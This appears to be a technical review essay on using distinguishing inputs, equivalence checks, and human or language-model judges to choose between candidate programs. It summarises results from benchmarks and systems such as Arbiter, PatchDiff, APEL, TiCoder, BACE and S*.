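
Language models used to be much worse at finding distinguishing inputs. In early 2025, Sinha, Goel and colleagues introduced REFUTE, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find counterexamples to faulty contest programs, and even the best models failed on the great majority. GPT-5.5 now finds counterexamples to most of the programs in a comparable test without running any code, but we can't measure the improvement exactly because the programs and test conditions differ.

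Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B tried to break 88% of the hard UOJ-Bench programs, but only 16% of its valid inputs worked. With tools, it tried to break only 64%, because it more often believed that a faulty program was correct, but 59% of its valid inputs worked. Training raised these figures to 76% and 70%. Only about 5% of Arbiter's inputs were invalid, so its remaining failures on these programs were mostly bugs it didn't notice or couldn't trigger.

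Even without tools, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found more counterexamples than Arbiter, so Arbiter's main advantage is its price. Deng and colleagues estimate that its output costs $0.0045 per program, compared with $0.29 for GPT-5.5, about 64 times as much, and $1.13 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Arbiter also found inputs that made some programs fail even though they had full marks on the official tests. One of these programs sorts cows into groups and then runs a loop whose number of iterations is the square of the group's size. Arbiter compared it with a simple solver on 2,000 small random cases and found no wrong answers, so it looked for slow cases by putting all 200,000 cows in one group, which made the loop run 40 billion times. Although this input is enormous, its right answer is obviously 0, because every cow plays the same strategy and so every game is a tie.

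Another program uses 0 to mean "no minimum has been set", but 0 can also be an actual minimum. Arbiter exposed this bug with an input that requires a one-element list whose minimum is 0. The list [0] is a valid answer, but the program reported that no answer exists.

### Do the inputs support Arbiter's explanations?

A program can fail on an input for a reason that Arbiter didn't identify, so a working counterexample doesn't prove that the explanation is right. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's explanations for programs written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They judged 332 correct, 65 incorrect and 3 too vague to be useful. Among explanations that came with an input and whose program compiled, the input worked for 71.6% of the correct ones and 10.3% of the others. A working input is therefore good evidence for an explanation, and a failed one is a reason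 to doubt it. Of the 65 incorrect explanations, 37 described a bug in a program that had received full marks and had no working input to support them.

Of the 163 correct explanations that identified a bug, 82.2% located its cause in the code and 54.0% also described how to fix it. This made them more useful for repairs than the inputs. In another experiment, two language models revised faulty programs using Arbiter's feedback. In ten of twelve settings, they scored higher with the verdict and explanation than with the verdict and counterexample. Adding the counterexample to the explanation did not consistently improve their scores.

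### Using Arbiter to choose a program

To choose among several programs, Deng and colleagues had Arbiter review each one separately and picked at random from those it accepted most often. They did not run the counterexamples on rival programs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved using 64 programs written by Qwen3-30B.

| Method | LiveCodeBench | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2 | 28.9 |
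| Agentic Verifier | 73.7 | 34.9 |
| Arbiter, one review per program | 82.6 | 43.6 |
| Arbiter, eight reviews per program | 84.6 | 46.3 |
| Perfect choice | 86.3 | 50.0 |

Arbiter's results are close to the best possible, but it wasn't compared with the Agentic Verifier under equal conditions. Deng and colleagues didn't match the amount of computing, and eight reviews of each of 64 programs make 512 investigations, each of which may involve many tool calls. They also took the Agentic Verifier's figures from Ma and colleagues but generated a new set of programs for Arbiter. The results therefore don't show that judging programs one at a time is better than comparing them in pairs with the same amount of computing.

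Arbiter might do better than a vote when most programs share a mistake. If 40 of the 64 programs share one, they form the largest group on every input that exposes it, so they win the vote however good the inputs are. Arbiter can still reject all 40, because its verdict on one program doesn't depend on what the others return.

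## What follows when no distinguishing input is found?

GPT-5.5, the most successful model in the tests by Deng and colleagues, found no working counterexample for almost a fifth of the faulty programs. A search for an input that distinguishes two programs can also fail when such an input exists.

When a search finds no distinguishing input, the programs may be equivalent, like program D and its copy with "≥" in place of ">". They may differ only on rare inputs, like a program and a copy with the extra line "if *x* = 731, return 0". Or the search may have been poor, as when a tester compares A and D only on random lists of twenty elements. The outputs match in all three cases, so the tester can't tell which case applies without considering how the search worked.

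### How much do matching outputs prove?

Suppose a fraction *p* of inputs distinguishes two programs, and we choose each test input independently at random. One input misses the difference with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 1%, 100 inputs all miss the difference 37% of the time, and 300 all miss it 5% of the time. If *p* is 0.1%, 300 inputs all miss it 74% of the time.

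We usually don't know *p*, but we can use the same formula to limit it. After *n* inputs without a difference, we look for the value of *p* at which this result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: if *n* random inputs show no difference, then *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

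For *n* = 1,000, the limit is about 0.3%. If the programs differed on more than 0.3% of inputs, a search of this size would find a difference at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean that *p* has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because that also depends on how likely a difference was before the search.

The limit also caps how much the choice between the programs can matter. When they return the same output, both are right or both are wrong, so if they differ on at most 0.3% of inputs, their reliability differs by at most 0.3 percentage points. That may be reason enough to pick the faster one, unless a rare failure would do serious harm.

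All of this holds only for the distribution of inputs that the tester sampled. A tester who tried a thousand random lists of twenty elements would almost certainly find no difference between A and D, and could correctly conclude from the rule that they differ on fewer than 0.3% of such lists. That limit is useless to someone whose lists have only one element, because the programs often differ on those. The rule also doesn't apply to inputs that a fuzzer makes by repeatedly modifying earlier ones, because they aren't independent. Such inputs may be better for finding differences, but failing to find one gives no limit on *p*.

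*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) uses the miss probability to justify treating programs as equivalent when they agree on a set of tests. Its system has language models write 100 programs for a task, groups those whose outputs match on every test, and returns a program from the largest group, or nothing if that group is too small. On LiveCodeBench, this reduced the share of returned programs that were wrong from about 65% to 2%.

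One paper argues that a few hundred random tests are enough because most real bugs affect "a sizable slice of the input space". But a language model chose the paper's test inputs, so the formula for random tests doesn't strictly apply, and some real bugs are much harder to find.

### Bugs that survive a contest's tests

The Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese programming site, lets users hack programs that have already received full marks. When a hack succeeds, the site adds the input to the problem's tests and rejudges every program that had full marks.

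*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes UOJ-Bench, which includes 1,046 programs that passed the site's standard tests but were later hacked, meaning that a user found an input on which they failed. The standard tests had not distinguished any of these programs from a correct solution, although a distinguishing input existed for each.

These programs don't show how common hidden bugs are, because Xu and colleagues chose only faulty ones. A second set contains 5,060 programs that still had full marks after the site added all earlier hacks to its tests. With repeated attempts, the language model GPT-OSS-120B found errors in more than 10% of them. The set deliberately favours problems with many past hacks, so the rate for the whole site is probably lower. However, the 10% leaves out any bugs the model missed.

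One failed attempt to find a distinguishing input is weak evidence that a program is correct. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in the study, broke only 44% of the 1,046 faulty programs with one attempt at each. When Xu and colleagues allowed it up to 100 attempts on each of 100 programs, it broke 93.

A hundred attempts failed to break 7 in 100 programs. If each attempt had the same 44% chance of success on every program, just ten attempts would leave only about 3 in 1,000 unbroken. Some programs are clearly much harder to break than others, so a method's average success rate doesn't show how long to search in a particular case. Xu and colleagues found that the failures typically involved bugs that only very specific inputs trigger, or programs that make random choices and are hard even for experts to break.

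### PatchDiff

Tests also miss differences in larger software projects. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct repairs. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for the opposite error, incorrect repairs that passed the tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, they studied 877 repairs, or *patches*, that three AI tools had written and the benchmark had accepted.

The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

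They then built PatchDiff, which looks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It compares each AI patch with the developers' patch as follows:

1. PatchDiff runs the existing tests and records which functions they call. It selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that contain or lead to the changed code.
2. For each function, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the relevant code, and requests ten test files that separate them.
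3. If a test file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets up to two chances to repair it.
4. PatchDiff runs each successful test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 (29.6%) of the accepted patches. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of them by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51, mostly because the task description didn't specify the wanted behaviour. Half of the incorrect patches had passed all the developers' tests.

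One of the incorrect patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a setting called "evaluate" was off. The AI's patch stopped the false reports by skipping the check whenever the setting was off. PatchDiff turned the setting off and tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version rejected the point, but the AI's accepted it.

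If the rate of 22 in 77 holds for all 260 patches, about 74 of them are incorrect. Another 23 patches failed the developers' full tests even though PatchDiff found no difference. These two groups make up about 11% of the accepted patches. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it counts none of the undecided patches as incorrect.

### Testing every small input

After a random search fails, a tester can try every input up to a certain size. For the largest-sum task, there are 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 lists of one to three elements with values from −2 to 2. These lists distinguish every pair of the programs A, B, C and D. For example, B returns 1 on [1, 1, −1] and D returns 2.

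D and its "≥" copy agree on all 155 lists. The tests don't cover longer lists or larger numbers, so they would miss a program whose sum overflows on such inputs.

If the task allows few enough inputs, testing them all and finding no difference proves that the two solutions are equivalent. A program that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer can cover in 72 minutes at a million tests per second. For a program that takes two such numbers, the same computer would need about 585,000 years.

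### Proving equivalence

A *bounded* proof covers every input up to some limit without running the programs on each one. For example, a solver might prove that two programs agree on every list of up to five 32-bit integers. A *full* proof must also cover longer lists, usually by showing that each step keeps the programs in agreement.

D and its copy are an easy case. They start with the same current and best sums, and the copy's extra update never changes the best sum, so both programs have the same sums after every element.

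No method can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs, but software can prove it for many restricted kinds of programs. A *superoptimizer* searches for a faster version of a short piece of machine code. It uses tests to reject most wrong versions quickly, then tries to prove that a version that passes is equivalent to the original. In one such pair, the original counts the 1s in a binary number with a loop, and the new version uses a single instruction.

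### Can language models judge equivalence?

That pair comes from *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 language models on 2,400 program pairs, half of them equivalent. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, classified 78.0% of all pairs correctly. In the two hardest of the six categories, no model exceeded 62.3% in one and 68.8% in the other, where guessing would give 50%.

Newer results depend heavily on the kind of program. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five mechanical changes to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable or swapping a plus and a minus. Qwen3-235B judged 99.69% of the pairs correctly when prompted to reason step by step, and 85.73% when it wasn't.

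*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) tested language models on contest programs that people had written independently. OpenAI's o4-mini scored lower on these than the 97% it scored on short programs with mechanical changes.

The overall scores can hide a strong preference for one answer, so the table separates the two kinds of pair.

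| Programs | Model | Equivalent pairs judged correctly | Different pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine code (EquiBench) | o3-mini | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| Graphics-card programs (EquiBench) | o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% |
| Short Python programs (SCRBench) | GPT-4.1 nano | 11.64% | 99.33% |
| Contest programs in C++ (Sun and colleagues) | o4-mini | 83% | 83% |
| Contest programs in Python (Sun and colleagues) | o4-mini | 80% | 93% |

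After a failed search, the judge mainly needs to know how far to trust the answer "equivalent". On EquiBench, where half of the pairs are equivalent, o3-mini's "equivalent" answers were correct 99% of the time for machine code, but only 74% of the time for graphics-card programs.

A model's answer about whether two programs are equivalent may be less reliable after a failed search, because the search has already removed the pairs with obvious differences. Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini was more likely to call different programs equivalent when the problem was harder, and that its answers often changed when they asked again. Li and colleagues removed a line that makes the parallel parts of a graphics-card program wait for each other. Without that line, the program can read data too early, but o3-mini still called it equivalent to the original.

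Both contest studies label two programs equivalent if both passed the contest's tests, so some of those pairs may differ on an input that the tests missed. A model that noticed the difference would be marked wrong. The models in the table all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A judge can check the answer "different" by asking the model for a distinguishing input, but can check "equivalent" only if the model writes a proof that software can verify.

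### Recording a failed search

An evaluator who finds no distinguishing input should record "no difference found" rather than a tie, and note how they searched and how much effort they put in. Otherwise readers can't tell a careful search from one that never ran.

Wang and colleagues compared PatchDiff with two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 patches. PatchDiff found a difference for 56 patches, and the other two found none. But Pynguin produced tests for only 3 patches, mostly because it kept crashing, and CoverUp for only 40, so each found no difference on most patches because it had no tests to run on them.

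PatchDiff also failed for several reasons. It skipped one patch that it couldn't read and 15 that were identical to the developers', which are the only true ties. For the remaining 61, it wrote tests but found no difference.

A useful record for D and its copy might read: "We found no difference on 1,000 independent random lists of 1 to 20 elements from −10 to 10, or on any of the 155 lists of up to three elements from −2 to 2. Both programs finished every run within two seconds." Another tester can repeat this search or start with large numbers, which it did not cover. If someone later proves the programs equivalent, the proof can replace the record.

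It also helps to record how often the method succeeds on pairs of programs known to differ. Suppose it finds the difference in 80% of them, and half the pairs a tester compares are equivalent. Out of 100 pairs, the search will fail on the 50 equivalent pairs and on 10 of the others, so a failed search still leaves a 1 in 6 chance that the programs differ. The real chance may be higher, since known differences are probably easier to find.

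Calling the result a tie can also cause errors when there are more than two candidates. If P is equivalent to Q and Q to R, then P is equivalent to R. But if P and Q differ on up to 0.3% of inputs, and so do Q and R, P and R may differ on up to 0.6%. A judge who has to choose before anyone finds a difference can still pick the faster or simpler program, but should record speed or simplicity as the reason.

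## Can a judge who cannot compare two programs compare their outputs on one input?

When a search finds a distinguishing input, someone still has to decide which output is right. This judge can be a person who couldn't choose between the programs by reading them. We run both programs on the input, hide the code, and show the judge the task, the input and the two outputs. If program A returns 7 and program B returns 4 for the list [2, −5, 3, 4], a judge who picks 7 favours A without having seen either program.

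The specification has to allow the input, and the input has to be small enough for the judge to reason about. Unless we already know that one output is right, the judge also needs the option to answer "neither". Without that option, either B or C would get credit for a wrong answer on an input like [3, 3, −1], where both programs are wrong. If the task accepts several outputs, the judge also needs the option to answer "both".

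A slow but simple reference solution can often supply the right answer, so the judge doesn't always have to work it out by hand. For some tasks, checking an output is much easier than producing one. If the task is to find a factor of 8,051 and the programs return 83 and 87, the judge can divide 8,051 by each number and see that only 83 is right, without knowing how to find factors.

Comparing two programs' outputs on one input is sometimes hardly easier than comparing the programs. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik et al., 2024) gives the example of asking someone for the 100th prime number. If two programs return 541 and 543, the judge can reject 543 because it is divisible by 3. But if they return 541 and 547, both numbers are prime, and the judge has to count primes. It would be better to ask for an earlier prime on which the programs also disagree, such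 as the 5th.

### APEL

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, tested this approach with people who couldn't have read the programs. The programs were SQL database queries that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, produced from requests in English. The researchers' system, APEL, finds a small database on which the queries return different results and asks a person which result is right. They suggest that similar questions could help people supervise AI systems whose outputs are too complex to check directly.

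One request is for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. The first query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and returns the names on both lists. The second finds students who own both animals and returns their first names. Even an expert can easily miss the difference.

Suppose Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat in the test database. The first query returns "Alice", because that name is on both lists. The second returns nothing. No student has both animals, so the empty result is right, and anyone can see this without knowing SQL.

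For each request, APEL collects 4,000 queries from Codex and discards those that don't run. It groups queries that return the same results on 1,000 random databases, treats each group as equivalent, and keeps the 16 most common groups. The more often Codex wrote a query from a group, the higher that group's starting probability of being correct.

### Choosing the most informative input

With 16 candidates, some inputs are much more useful than others. APEL measures this by *expected information gain*, the amount by which it expects the judge's answer to reduce its uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*,

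H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the candidates and *p* is each one's probability of being correct. Four equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a single certain candidate has 0.

Suppose programs A, B, C and D are equally likely to be correct and the judge never makes a mistake. On [3, 3, −1], A and D return 6, B returns 5 and C returns 3. The right answer is 6 half the time, which leaves A and D and an entropy of 1 bit. Otherwise only one candidate is left, with an entropy of 0. The expected entropy therefore falls from 2 bits to 0.5 bits, an expected gain of 1.5 bits.

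| Input | Outputs | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 3, −1] | 6 (A and D), 5 (B), 3 (C) | 1.5 bits |
| [2, −5, 3, 4] | 7 (A and D), 4 (B and C) | 1 bit |
| [−3, −1] | 0 (A), −1 (B, C and D) | 0.81 bits |

An input on which all the candidates agree has a gain of 0. If the judge can make mistakes, the gains in the table are smaller, because each answer is less reliable.

A large database often separates more queries than a small one, but nobody could work out the right result by looking at it. APEL therefore limits the database to 30 records and searches for a good one by a method that Zhong and colleagues call "fuzz-then-drop":

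1. It generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest expected gain.
2. It removes a random 5% of the records. If this lowers the gain, it tries up to 19 other random removals and, if they all lower it, accepts the best of them.
3. It repeats the removals and, from all the databases of 30 records or fewer along the way, picks the one with the highest gain.
4. It runs the whole search three times, keeps the best result, and removes any tables and columns that none of the queries mention.

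This resembles delta debugging, but it has to preserve the differences among up to 16 candidates instead of one difference between two.

The search's first databases often confused people. One put the United States in Asia. With others, people had to find the highest age in a group of one person or an empty group. Zhong and colleagues changed the search to copy values from real databases and avoid such trivial questions. It also avoids giving two people the same name unless the real database does. This rule would exclude the two Alices, so APEL drops it when it can't otherwise find an informative database.

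### Allowing for mistaken answers

The simplest way to use an answer is to eliminate every query that returned something else. But people make mistakes, and one mistake would eliminate the correct query for good. APEL lowers the probability of those queries instead, using Bayes' theorem:

new probability of a query ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if the query is correct.

In the study, APEL modeled a person as knowing the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise picking an option at random. The Alice example has three options: "Alice", the empty result and "none of the above". Under this model, a person picks the right one with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.1.

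Suppose Codex's attempts give the faulty query a probability of 60% and the correct one 40%, and the person picks the empty result. The new weights are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the correct query's probability rises to 0.32/0.38, or 84%. If a second person agrees, it rises to 98%. If the second person picks "Alice", the two answers cancel out and the probabilities return to 60% and 40%.

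### How well did the non-programmers do?

Zhong and colleagues first simulated a judge who always answers correctly. They used Spider, a collection of English requests for which database experts had written SQL queries. Codex's most likely query was right for 72% of the requests. APEL raised this to 91% by asking up to three questions per request. The databases for one request had about 10 records in total, compared with 33,295 in Spider's original databases.

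A single question about the original database gave 86%, and a single question about one of APEL's small databases gave 81%. So shrinking the database lost some information, and APEL made up for it by asking more questions. A real person couldn't have answered the questions about the large databases anyway.

Eleven university students who had no computer science degree and had never used SQL took part in the human study. After watching a 12-minute video, they answered questions about 240 requests. Each question showed a small database, up to six possible results and "none of the above". On average, 2.5 students worked on each request, and each answered 1.84 questions about it.

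The table shows the percentage of requests for which each method produced a correct query.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most likely query | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| Eliminating queries by one student's answers | 75 | 71 | 65 | 49 | 67 |
| APEL, weighing all the students' answers | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Spider's original experts | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
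| Best possible choice from Codex's queries | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

The students chose the right option only 72% of the time. On easy requests, eliminating queries by one student's answers did slightly worse than trusting Codex. Weighing everyone's answers worked better, partly because Zhong and colleagues estimated how often each student guessed. They based this estimate on how often the student agreed with the others and with Codex, so they didn't need to know the right answers.

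The students matched the experts overall, but the experts had to write each query from scratch, while the students only chose among queries that Codex had written. The comparison also depends on what counts as correct. Two of the researchers answered all the questions themselves using APEL, and corrected Spider's query for 61 of the 240 requests. This may favour APEL, although they kept the original query whenever a request was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections.

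Many of the experts' mistakes were easy to expose with a small example. For "Who is the youngest person?", the expert's query returned only one name even if several people tied for youngest. Another query was meant to list singers with their number of concerts but left out singers who had given none.

The students' mistakes had several causes. Some questions needed tedious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456 or averaging eight nine-digit numbers. Some databases contained ages that didn't match the birthdays. Other questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked how many friends Kyle has when the database contained two students called Kyle. The number of records is a crude measure of a question's difficulty, since a database with only eight records can still require a tedious calculation.

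These are 2022 results with Codex, and current models write much better queries. A better model would raise the 59% and probably the 88%, but it wouldn't make people better at reading a small table.

### Is it easier to recognise an output than to produce one?

Fakhoury and colleagues studied 15 programmers using TiCoder, a system that clarifies what a user wants by asking about test cases. It prioritizes tests that split the candidate programs into two roughly equal groups. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for the elements two lists share. If both lists contain 1 twice, some programs return it once and others return it twice, and the user's answer shows which behavior they want. The user can also answer that the input is outside the task, in which case TiCoder eliminates no programs.

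Each programmer did three tasks. In each, they could run the code and had to find the correct program among five or say that none was correct. They got no help with one task. For another, TiCoder first showed them two inputs with an output for each, and they decided whether each output was right. For the remaining task, they supplied the two outputs themselves. TiCoder then removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

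| Help from TiCoder | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Judging an output | 84% |
| Supplying an output | 64% |

With so few people, only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it. When people had to supply the output, half answered 3, which is the first gap inside the list.

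Seeing the right output seems to have reminded them that the count starts at 0. But Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. A judge comparing two programs would see both 0 and 3, which should make the overlooked condition easier to notice, though this study didn't test that.

A newer study also found that people often get concrete outputs wrong. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) had 18 computer science students work out what a program should return for a given table, photograph or piece of nested data, and only 64.1% of their answers were correct. They did best on tables, at 86.7%, and worst on nested data, at 54.1%. One student, counting how often each address appeared in a list of four messages, wrote 2 instead of 3. In one photograph, students had to find an out-of-focus bicycle partly hidden behind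 other objects.

The result shows that even a small input can be hard to judge. But these students had to produce the output themselves, so it doesn't show how often they would have chosen correctly between two outputs.

### When nobody knows which output is right

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) describes a system that works without a judge. A language model writes a set of programs and a set of tests, and BACE gives each program and each test a probability of being correct. If two programs have passed and failed the same tests, the model looks for an input on which their outputs differ, using a method adapted from Mokav. BACE then makes two tests from this input, one for each output. For A and B on [2, −5, 3, 4], the expected output is 7 in one test and 4 in the other.

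BACE updates these probabilities each time a program passes or fails a test. It assumes that a correct program always passes a correct test and passes a wrong one 10% of the time. An incorrect program passes a correct test 20% of the time and a wrong one 25% of the time. If a program is correct with probability *b* and passes a test, the odds that the test is correct are multiplied by

(*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)) / (0.1*b* + 0.25(1 − *b*)).

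This is 8 when *b* is 90% and 0.8 when *b* is 0, so passing a program that is almost certainly wrong counts slightly against a test.

If two programs are equally likely to be correct, we can't tell from the programs alone which output is right. BACE needs outside evidence, so it uses the examples in the task description, which it treats as certain to be correct. It sets the probability that a program is correct to 0 if the program fails any of these examples.

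Suppose programs A, B and C and both rival tests all start at 20%, and the description says that the answer for [1, 2] is 3. A and B pass this example and rise to 56%. C returns 2 and falls to 0. A and B have equal and opposite effects on the rival tests, so C breaks the tie. C agrees with B that the answer for [2, −5, 3, 4] is 4, which now counts against 4. The test that expects 7 ends up at 31%, and the one that expects 4 at 25%. (BACE also has a setting that can make each update smaller, which this calculation leaves out.)

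The result depends heavily on the example. If the description had instead said that the answer for [−3, −1] is −1, A would have failed, and B and C would have passed. The same formulas would then give 80% to the test that expects 4 and 4% to the one that expects 7, although 7 is right. A's bug doesn't affect this input, but B and C make the same mistake on it.

Silva and Perera write that one of the two rival tests must be wrong. This is true if the task accepts only one output, but both tests can be wrong. BACE allows for this because it can lower the probability of both.

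On 80 recent programming problems, BACE solved 72.5% with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 57.5% when the model wrote a single program and 67.5% for the best competing system. AgentCoder, which treats its generated tests as correct, solved only 52.1%, which suggests that relying on unchecked tests can be worse than using none. But Silva and Perera didn't measure how much of BACE's improvement came from the rival tests. On the 37 hardest problems, letting the tests change along with the programs raised the success rate from 44.1% to 49.6%, but that comparison covered every kind of generated test, and the results varied by several points between runs.

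### The effect of one wrong answer

A mistake about one detail may not affect the verdict when a judge compares whole programs, but if the verdict depends on a single input, a mistake about that input reverses it. Fakhoury and colleagues found that this is a serious risk for TiCoder. If the user gives a wrong answer about a test, the system eliminates every correct program, leaving the user to choose a faulty one or say that none is right. The researchers recommend letting users skip questions they aren't sure about.

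If each answer eliminates programs, asking more questions can increase the risk of eliminating the correct one. Suppose a judge is right 72% of the time, like the students in APEL's study, and makes each mistake independently. The chance that three answers in a row are all correct is 0.72³, or 37%. Asking three such judges the same question and taking the majority answer is safer, because the majority is right 81% of the time. But a majority vote doesn't help if the task is ambiguous and most judges misread it in the same way.

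Even if the judge correctly picks the better output, the other program may do better on another input. The outputs also don't show qualities such as readability.

Barnaby and colleagues try to learn more from each answer by asking about a class of inputs. Their system, Socrates, looks for a condition under which the candidate programs behave differently, groups the programs by what they do, and offers each group's behaviour as a possible answer. For the largest-sum task, the question might be, "If every number in the list is negative, should the program return 0 or the largest number?" The answer would show that A is wrong on all such lists.

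The students answered 88.5% of these general questions correctly, compared with 64.1% of the questions about concrete inputs. However, they chose from a few options in the general questions and had to produce the answer in the concrete ones, so either the generality or the answer format could explain the higher score. A general question also covers only one class of inputs. To learn that B has a bug too, the judge would need another question, about lists whose best segment is neither a single element nor the whole list.

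## Does choosing by distinguishing inputs pick better programs than reading the code?

A fair test would give the same judge the same pairs of programs twice, once with the code and once with only the outputs on a distinguishing input. In the closest published comparison, choosing by distinguishing inputs led to a correct program about two percentage points more often than reading the code did. Studies have reported larger gains, but over other methods, such as voting.

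### How well do language models compare programs by reading them?

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models as judges of code. In one task, the judge gets a programming problem and two solutions, one correct and one faulty, and has to pick the correct one. The table shows how often five of the judges picked correctly in the benchmark's 2025 version. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

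| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 90.0% | 62.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.6% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5% | 78.1% | 47.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% | 61.8% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 72.1% | 60.6% | 42.9% | 57.4% |

The first three judges are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Qwen3-8B easily beat Self-Taught-70B, which is almost nine times as large and was specially trained as a judge. But even Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on only 62% of the pairs from hard problems.

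Choosing from a larger pool is harder, because one wrong judgment can eliminate the correct program. In another test, the judge compared a correct program with every faulty one in a pool of five, and passed only if it never preferred a faulty one. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 82% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but only 42% when it had written them itself.

Details unrelated to correctness also affected the judges. In the 2025 version, swapping the order of the two programs changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Jiang and colleagues report that judges are sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

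Other studies found similar problems. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), some prompt additions that favoured the first answer raised overall accuracy by 5 to 10 points when that answer was right and lowered it by 5 to 12 points when it was wrong. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), which compared judges with developers' preferences instead of correct answers, also found strong position bias, often worse in models fine-tuned as judges.

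Variable names and comments can't mislead a judge that sees only outputs, but the order of the outputs still can, because one has to come first. A simple safeguard is to ask the judge twice, swapping the outputs the second time, and ignore any answer that changes.

### How S* chooses a program

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S∗*, describe a system that writes many programs for a task and then chooses one with the help of distinguishing inputs. It works as follows:

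1. A language model writes 16 programs. It revises each one up to twice if it fails the *public tests*, the few examples that come with the problem.
2. A model writes some test inputs. S* runs the programs on them and groups those that return the same outputs.
3. For each pair of groups, S* takes one program from each, and the model writes new inputs to distinguish the two.
4. S* runs both programs on these inputs. The model uses the results to pick the better program, and that program's group gets a point.
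5. S* returns a random program from the group with the most points. (Several groups can tie, for example when three groups beat each other in a cycle.)

The model only has to choose which of two results fits the task better, without working out the expected output in advance.

One program represents its whole group in step 4, which can cause a mistake even if the model judges every output correctly. Suppose the pool contains programs A, B, C and D, and the first test input is [2, −5, 3, 4]. A and D return 7, and B and C return 4, so there are two groups. S* might then pick A and B to represent them and compare them on [−3, −1]. A returns 0 and B returns −1, so the model correctly prefers B. The group with B and C gets the point, so S* returns one of these faulty programs even though D is correct. More test inputs in step 2 would make this less likely, because they could separate A from D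 before the comparison.

### Did distinguishing inputs help S*?

Li, Cao and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among eight programs for problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. All four first removed programs that failed the public tests.

- The first method picked one of the remaining programs at random.
- The second had GPT-4o mini write more tests, including the expected outputs, and chose the program that passed the most.
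- The third had a language model compare the programs in pairs by reading them.
- The fourth used distinguishing inputs, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with one column for each model that wrote the programs.

| Method | Qwen-Coder-7B | Qwen-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests only | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 | 53.8 |
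| Generated tests | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 | 55.3 |
| Reading the code | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 | 55.6 |
| Distinguishing inputs | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 | 57.5 |

Distinguishing inputs did best for all four models, but beat reading the code by an average of only 1.9 points. This version of LiveCodeBench has fewer than 511 problems, so the gain is fewer than ten problems per model on average. Li, Cao and colleagues ran each experiment once, on the same problems they had used to choose the system's settings. The agreement across models is encouraging, but a second run could easily change the size of the gain.

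The paper reports an average of 53.1 for generated tests, below the 53.8 for public tests alone, but its four individual results for generated tests average 55.3. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that generated tests brought no improvement, and attribute this to errors in the expected outputs. If the individual results are right, generated tests helped three models and made no difference for the fourth, so this conclusion is doubtful.

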